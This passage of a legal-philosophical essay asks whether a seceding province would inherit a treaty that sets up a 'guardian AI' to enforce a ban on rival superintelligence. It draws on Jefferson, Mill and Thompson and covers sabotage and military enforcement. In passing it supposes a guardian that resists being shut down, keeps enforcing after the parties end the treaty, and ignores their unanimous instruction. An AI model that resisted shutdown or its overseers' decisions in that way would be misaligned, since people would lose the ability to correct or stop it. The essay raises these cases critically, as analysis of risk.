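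No AI is a subject of international law today. Domestic law is more flexible. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) gives the examples of temples in India and a river in New Zealand that have legal personality. He concludes that most legal systems could grant it to AI systems, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. His main worry is that people would use the AI to escape blame. If a self-driving car were its own legal person and owned nothing, the manufacturer could tell victims to claim damages from the car. If a guardian AI disabled a hospital's computers by mistake, a council could use the guardian to escape blame in the same way.

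Legal personality under one country's law would not make the AI a treaty party. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the UN had international personality because its members had given it tasks that it could not perform without it. States could perhaps do the same for an AI. Giving personality to the organization that runs the AI would be safer, because people would remain answerable. But if all the member states merged into one, the organization would have only one member and could hardly hold it to the agreement.

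Developers could also make an AI follow a treaty without making the AI a party to it. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. These agents could continue to apply an old agreement in a new state, a possibility that the law of succession does not cover. If the province's ministries kept using agents designed to follow the guardian agreement, the agents would refuse work that the agreement prohibits, even if it no longer bound the province.

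### Enforcement against a state outside the agreement

A guardian might also act directly against a state that had no obligations to it. The draft by Scher and colleagues, which relies on governments rather than a guardian, shows what such enforcement could look like. Article XII permits "Protective Actions" when credible evidence shows that a state or other actor, whether or not a party, is developing, or is about to develop, superintelligence in breach of the agreement's rules. Parties may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military action.

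Under the article, any use of these powers must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Unless time is short, the acting state must first try other steps, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime, and it must publicly explain what would make it stop. The draft's Executive Council reviews each action.

A province that started a prohibited project could therefore face a strike whether or not it had inherited the treaty, but inheritance would affect its right to object. In Article XII, the parties agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate. Only a province bound by the treaty would have given up those responses, as far as a treaty can make it do so.

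Even a party's advance consent might not be enough to justify using force against it, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties and the prohibition of aggression is a peremptory rule. The African Union's founding treaty is some precedent for such consent, as it gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether a clause like this could justify force against a government that objected at the time of the intervention.

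### Self-defence and necessity

Attacking a state outside the agreement would face an objection under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits the threat or use of force against other states. The Charter makes exceptions for force that the Security Council authorizes and, under Article 51, for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI system at home is not an armed attack, and 150 other states cannot make it one by agreeing among themselves. Using an AI to carry out the strike would not give them any additional right to use force.

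Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence. They reason that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone so quickly that states may have to act before it exists. Many lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen. The usual test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American ship that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, said the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

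A system about to escape control might pass that test, if anyone could recognize the moment, but a half-built data centre would not. The feared catastrophe might also be an accident, in which case the builder would not be attacking anyone.

The precedents in the draft mostly show what powerful states do rather than what the law allows. No government has publicly accepted responsibility for Stuxnet, the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, so none has defended it as lawful. The draft also cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which many governments condemned. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea, which the draft cites too, have a much firmer legal basis because the Council imposed them. A companion text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*,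 comes with the admission that its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

Necessity, a separate defence, can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if this was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Hungary relied on it in the Danube case, claiming that the dams threatened its environment and water supply. The International Court of Justice found the dangers too uncertain, but accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain enough.

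This would help a guardian's supporters with timing but not with proof. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. That figure is alarming but far short of certainty, and the chance that any one province's project would cause extinction is presumably lower still.

Necessity also cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory rule, such as the ban on aggression, however great the danger. It might excuse seizing a shipment of chips or remotely disabling a data centre, if this fell short of armed force, but it could hardly excuse an airstrike that amounted to aggression.

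A different reply is that the outsider has duties of its own. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, partly because of the right to life. On this argument, neither medical research nor national defence could justify AI development that ended in humanity losing control and dying out. If the province were breaching such a duty, some states might be entitled to suspend their own obligations to it, for example under a trade agreement, though the law on these countermeasures excludes force.

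The guardian's operators could therefore monitor an outsider from a distance and cut off its supply of chips with fairly little legal risk. Sabotage could be challenged as unlawful. An armed strike would normally require either authorization from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto it, or evidence that an attack was about to begin.

### An enforcer that could outlast the parties

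Governments that exceed their legal powers eventually lose office or weaken, and their successors may change course. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that an institution run by AI might not change this way. Human institutions drift because their members die and the next generation has other aims. An AI could store its goals digitally, keep copies in many places and correct any errors. It could settle doubts about its instructions by consulting preserved systems that understood what the founders meant, and reset any part of itself that had drifted.

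They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue the same aims for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. A successful guardian agreement would come close to meeting that condition. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* similarly argues that explosive technological progress could quickly bring many new ways to make institutions last.

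The argument depends on developers being able to build an AI that reliably keeps the goals they give it, and Muehlhauser and Salamon considered building such an AI most of the problem. At most, the argument shows that such permanence would be possible. It does not show that states would want it or could agree on the goals.

A guardian that did last this long would not depend on the law of succession to keep operating. Most proposals for limiting AI development are for temporary limits, as Finke notes. However, the end of a treaty would stop the guardian only if its designers had built it to stop then. If all the parties merged, the guardian could go on enforcing an agreement that no longer existed. The parties could also end the agreement by unanimous consent and find that the guardian did not respond, because its instructions did not specify whose decision to obey.

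Goertzel's safeguards would do little to help a new state. His guardian would eventually hand over control, but to another AI, not to governments. It would refrain from actions that a strong majority of humanity opposed, but even if all five million people in a province objected, they would be less than a tenth of one percent of humanity.

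## Whether a later community ought to be bound

Even if Article 34 bound their province to the guardian agreement, five million people who objected to a guardian AI might still have a moral argument against being bound. They could ask what justified the rule. Thomas Jefferson wrote about both sides of this problem within four years, and his two answers are hard to reconcile.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

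In September 1789, Jefferson was the American minister in Paris, where the French were writing a constitution and arguing over the monarchy's debts. In his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), he argued that one generation has no right to bind another, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and enjoy its produce without owning it. Jefferson reasoned that when a man dies, his land returns to society, which may give it to his children or his creditors, but only under laws of its own choosing. The man has no natural right to burden the land's next holder with his debts, and Jefferson thought a whole generation had no more power to do this than its members.

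To find how long a generation could bind itself, Jefferson imagined one whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he looked instead for when most of the adults alive at the time of a commitment would have died. Using the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables, he calculated that a society with 23,994 births a year would have 348,417 members over 21, and that half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to nineteen years. The same method would probably give more than thirty years for a rich country today, but an eighty-year-old guardian agreement would be well past either limit.

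Jefferson's main example was a foreign loan. He imagined that two French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled the whole income from French land, and he denied that the living French would have to surrender their country to the lenders. He applied the same limit to laws and constitutions, and called enforcing one after nineteen years "an act of force and not of right". He also answered the objection that people can always repeal what they dislike. He argued that representation is unequal, factions capture public councils and bribery corrupts them, so a law that expires is easier to control than one that has to be repealed.

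Madison replied, in a letter reprinted by the University of Chicago Press, that the doctrine seemed "not in all respects compatible with the course of human affairs". According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, he argued that improvements made by the dead create a debt for the living who benefit from them. If a guardian had prevented a catastrophe, the province's people would have benefited enormously. But such a debt has some limit, and Madison's argument does not show how long it would bind them.

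### Jefferson on the French treaties

By April 1793, when Jefferson was secretary of state, France had executed its king and become a republic. Alexander Hamilton, the treasury secretary, thought the United States could suspend its 1778 treaties with France until the new government settled down. *Cabinet Paper to the President*, reprinted by Teaching American History, makes the case for this and claims a right to renounce the treaties if the changes in France made them "disadvantageous or dangerous".

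In his *Opinion on the Treaties with France* (1793), Jefferson argued that the treaties were between two nations, both of which still existed although each had changed its form of government. Under the modern rule, too, a revolution does not by itself end a state's treaties. Jefferson accepted that danger could release a nation from a treaty, but only if the danger was great, inevitable and imminent. A possible danger was not enough, because every contract carries some. The endangered nation could drop only the part of the treaty that caused the danger, and the other side could then choose to treat the whole treaty as void. The nation that withheld performance also owed compensation where compensation was possible.

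The two positions may be consistent, because the French treaties were fifteen years old and, even on the reasoning of 1789, had four years left to run. The commitments also differed. In the Genoese example one generation spends the money and the next repays it, whereas France and the United States had each promised the other something and could both still benefit.

The reasons behind the two positions are much harder to reconcile. In his 1793 opinion, Jefferson relied on the idea that a nation outlives its governments, and quoted the Dutch jurist Grotius, who described a free people as "a permanent thing". In his 1789 letter, he had written that one generation is to another as one independent nation is to another. On that view, a nation hardly lasts long enough to owe anything for eighty years. Jefferson did not mention a time limit in 1793, though the letter could be read as putting one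 on the opinion.

Neither position fully supports the province's case. The 1793 opinion binds a nation because it is still the same nation, which the province would deny about itself. The 1789 letter would release the province, but it would also release the parent state. If the parent state's young citizens have to keep a treaty that their great-grandparents made, the treaty's age alone cannot excuse young people in the province, so the province has to argue that it is a separate people.

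### Mill on foresight and equal terms

In late October 1870 Russia announced it would no longer observe the clauses of the 1856 Treaty of Paris that kept warships out of the Black Sea. Those clauses dated from Russia's defeat in the Crimean War, and some people in Britain wanted to fight to keep them. The philosopher John Stuart Mill responded in "Treaty Obligations" (1870), an essay in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI*. He thought that Russia had behaved badly but that a war to enforce the clauses would be worse. He proposed two rules for avoiding such disputes.

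One of Mill's rules was that nations should not impose conditions that they cannot reasonably expect the other side to keep. He meant restrictions that other nations do not share, such as a cap on one country's fleet or a ban on fortifying places in its own territory. He would allow these, if at all, only as a temporary penalty for wrongdoing, and the penalty should end once most of the adult population had grown up since the offence. In a population of constant size, this time limit is the same as Jefferson's, but Mill applied it only to penalties.

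Mill's other rule was that treaties should last for a fixed number of years. He argued that nations had no right to make or impose commitments that went beyond "human foresight", because changed circumstances might make it wrong or unwise to keep them. Treaties for mutual benefit could come up for renewal at intervals, and their terms could protect each side from undue loss if the other did not renew. The 1856 treaty had no end date and lasted fourteen years. He guessed that Russia would have kept it for a fixed term of twenty or even twenty-five years.

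People can foresee developments in advanced AI only a very short time ahead, so Mill's rule would count heavily against a guardian agreement of unlimited duration. It fits much better with proposals for a five-year term. But Mill assumed that nearly every treaty could protect its parties from the consequences of non-renewal, and a guardian agreement may be an exception. If a state left and its AI project went badly wrong, no clause could make up for the loss. Mill's principle of equality would also apply to the terms. A ban on rival systems would satisfy it if the ban applied to everyone, but a permanent veto for the founding states alone would not.

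The Spectator's *The Peacemongers*, published in November 1870, attacked the position Mill had taken in letters to the press. It argued that Britain had made a specific promise to Turkey, a weaker state that was entitled to rely on it. It also argued that fixed terms for treaties would require a congress every few years, and that each expiry might bring a war. The magazine suggested that treaties might instead have no end date but allow withdrawal on one year's notice. It admitted that any such arrangement depends on respect for treaties in general, because a government that breaks a treaty can also ignore its notice clause.

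In 1871 the powers reached a compromise at a conference in London. They lifted the Black Sea restrictions but declared that no state could free itself from a treaty without the consent of the other parties.

### Why a new state might owe its predecessor's promises

The Australian philosopher Janna Thompson asked why people should honour commitments made before they were born. *Janna Thompson's "Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity"*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page from God and the Good Life, quotes her answer at length. People care about what will happen to their children, projects and reputations after they die. She calls these *lifetime-transcending interests* and thinks a life without any would hardly be meaningful. These interests lead people to make demands on those who will outlive them.

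One of her examples is an atheist whose fundamentalist aunt wants a Christian burial with all her organs intact. He would rather donate her organs and cremate her body. But he also wants his own survivors to respect his wish to be a donor, so he has reason to support a practice that protects both their wishes.

Governments make treaties that they expect later generations to keep, so a people that wants its own treaties to last has reason to keep the ones it inherits, unless it has a good moral reason not to. But Thompson thought that nobody is entitled to make successors share their ideals or carry on their projects. A promise not to build dangerous AI systems looks like something one generation could fairly ask the next to keep. Asking every later generation to live under a particular guardian AI comes closer to making them carry on the founders' project.

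Thompson's argument works best within a single continuing community, and the province would say that it is a new one. Her supporters could borrow a nineteenth-century idea that Craven calls "popular continuity". On this view, a change of sovereignty replaces the state's political personality but not its social personality, which consists of the people and their legal condition. The province's people belonged to the community that made the treaty, and independence did not end their connection to it.

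A simpler test is whether the new government would hold one of its own regions to its treaties if that region later broke away. If it would, it can hardly refuse its parent state's treaties on principle. A government could escape Thompson's argument entirely by making only short treaties and claiming nothing from its own successors.

Other states have a claim based on their reliance on the agreement, however the province sees its own future. In 1793 Jefferson quoted the Swiss jurist Vattel, who described promises as our security for whatever cannot be handed over on the spot. Under a guardian agreement, some parties might have closed AI programmes that they could not quickly rebuild, trusting everyone else to hold back too. They would have reason to complain if part of the covered territory were suddenly released from the agreement. But their reliance justifies notice, time to adjust or compensation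 at least as well as it justifies permanent obedience. The parties also knew that states sometimes break up, and could have planned for it.

States might also reorganize themselves to escape their duties. If every new state started free of the agreement, a government could give independence to a small island with a data centre on it and then buy the island's computing power. Hardly any government would divide its country to escape an ordinary treaty, because it would lose far more than it gained, but the chance to build a superintelligence might be worth it. This risk is a good reason to disregard sham separations and to hold the parent state responsible for facilities it gives away, but not to bind a province that spent decades seeking independence against the parent state's wishes.

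### Consent, self-determination and the colonies

The main argument against binding a new state is that it never consented. Craven objects that universal succession burdens it anyway, for the sake of "some inchoate systemic interest in legal continuity". He also points out that the rules on succession differ from most international law, such as the rules on diplomacy or the sea, which states live under every day. Existing states write the succession rules, but the consequences fall on new states, because the rules set the conditions under which they come into existence. This weakens the usual reply that a new state tacitly accepts international law when it joins the community of states.

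However, an objection based on consent alone would apply equally to the parent state, where after eighty years almost nobody would have agreed to the treaty either. The parent's citizens do have some control over it, because they elect the government that sits on the guardian's council, and that government can seek amendments or use an exit clause if there is one. The province's people shared this control until independence and would regain it if the other parties gave them a seat. Their objection is therefore most serious if they would inherit the duties without a vote.

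Self-determination gives the province a better argument, because the right belongs to a people and not just to individuals. It explains why a new political community might deserve a fresh choice when its parent does not. But the right protects a people's control over its own affairs, and whether to build a system that could kill people on other continents is not only the province's affair.

Former colonies have the clearest case for not being bound. Colonial powers committed them to treaties on extradition, trade and rivers without their participation, and the 1978 Convention gave them a clean slate. The arguments for inheriting treaties do little to challenge that rule. Thompson's reasoning does not cover promises made by a foreign ruler, and a colony that becomes independent is not dodging its obligations. The argument from reliance is also weak. In 1789 Jefferson compared people who had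 paid for feudal privileges to "bona fide purchasers of what the seller had no right to convey". In his view, they had acted honestly, but the living owed them nothing as of right. States that relied on a colonial power's signature are in much the same position, and their complaint is against the colonial power.

A province that its parent excluded from politics has almost as strong a case, although Article 34 makes no exception for it.

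### When one defector could endanger everyone

A ban on rival superintelligence might fail if one new state stayed outside it, whereas most large treaties can survive such an absence. This seems to strengthen the case for binding the province. The other parties would be relying on the ban for their lives, and compensation would be useless to them if it failed.

If a project could kill people everywhere, a province that seceded or a former colony would wrong them by running it, even if the state it left had never signed a treaty. The duty not to endanger others therefore applies even to states for which the arguments from inheritance fail.

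This duty is also narrower than the one the agreement would impose. It would not require the province to host the guardian's hardware, pay for the guardian or accept its authority. A province could meet it by building no advanced AI and letting others verify this.

The inherited treaty would still be useful, because governments will disagree about which projects are dangerous, and a government that expects to profit from a project is a poor judge of its safety. An agreed limit, such as a cap on computing power, determines which projects are allowed before anyone has invested in breaking it. A new state would have good reason to keep to the existing limit until it had persuaded others that a different one was safe. Jefferson accepted that nations must judge for themselves when a danger releases them from a treaty. He expected conscience and world opinion to correct their mistakes, but that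 correction might come too late if the mistake involved a superintelligent system.

### When a mistake could be permanent

The possibility of an irreversible mistake mostly helps the province's case. Mill's concern about foresight applies fully to a commitment that nobody could end once circumstances changed. Jefferson thought repeal was too difficult even with an ordinary legislature, and a guardian that resisted being shut down could make it impossible. He also quoted Vattel's view that a treaty ruinous to the state is void because no ruler has authority to make one. By that reasoning, the founders could not validly commit their people to a guardian that later destroyed them, though the province would have to show actual ruin, not just a risk of it.

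Even Thompson's theory, which generally favours inherited commitments, partly supports the province's case. She describes a city that demolishes historic buildings that earlier generations had preserved. The next generation loses the chance to value them, and she counts this as a harm even if nobody feels the loss. Founders who installed an irremovable guardian would deprive later generations of a much more important choice.

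Supporters of the guardian would answer that extinction is also irreversible and would leave no later community to make choices. They are right, so irreversibility alone cannot decide the question, but it does favour protection that people can later lift. A ban on rival systems, reviewed every twenty years, could prevent a catastrophe and still end if it proved mistaken. The province therefore has a stronger duty to keep the ban than to accept a guardian that nobody can switch off. Supporters might object that the ban would fail without the guardian to enforce it, but they would then have to show that no reversible form of enforcement would work.

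If the guardian could not be switched off, the province's duty to accept it would make little practical difference. The founders, more than anyone, would need to answer the moral question before turning the guardian on.

### Duties short of inheritance

A province that was free to reject the agreement would still have obligations to the other parties. Mill thought Russia should have exhausted every effort to gain its freedom by general consent, and accepted some sacrifice for it, before asserting its right. The province could follow this advice by promptly announcing which duties it rejected and keeping its restricted facilities closed, with inspectors present, while it negotiated.

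Jefferson's limits on escaping a treaty are also useful here. The province should reject only the parts it cannot accept, and compensate others where it can. If the other parties had paid for a guardian site on its territory, it could return the hardware and should not simply keep it.

A duty to negotiate must not bind the province as firmly as inheriting the treaty would. That would happen if the other parties could hold the province to the agreement just by refusing every offer. A deadline of two or three years would prevent this. After that, the province would no longer be held to the agreement, but it would still be subject to customary law and the duty not to endanger others.

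The other parties would also have a duty to offer the province a vote on any rules they want it to keep, and not to go to war merely because it refused to join. Mill thought it wrong to inflict war on millions of innocent people to enforce an obligation that nobody should have imposed. He preferred France's response when Austria, Prussia and Russia broke the Vienna treaties by destroying the Republic of Cracow. France declared that it would not use force, but reserved whatever rights the breach had restored to it.

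The parties to a guardian agreement could similarly refuse to sell chips to a province that stayed outside. Mill's restraint would be much harder to follow if the province began to build a rival superintelligence. If the parties then used force, they would have to justify it by the danger, because the province would have broken no promise of its own.
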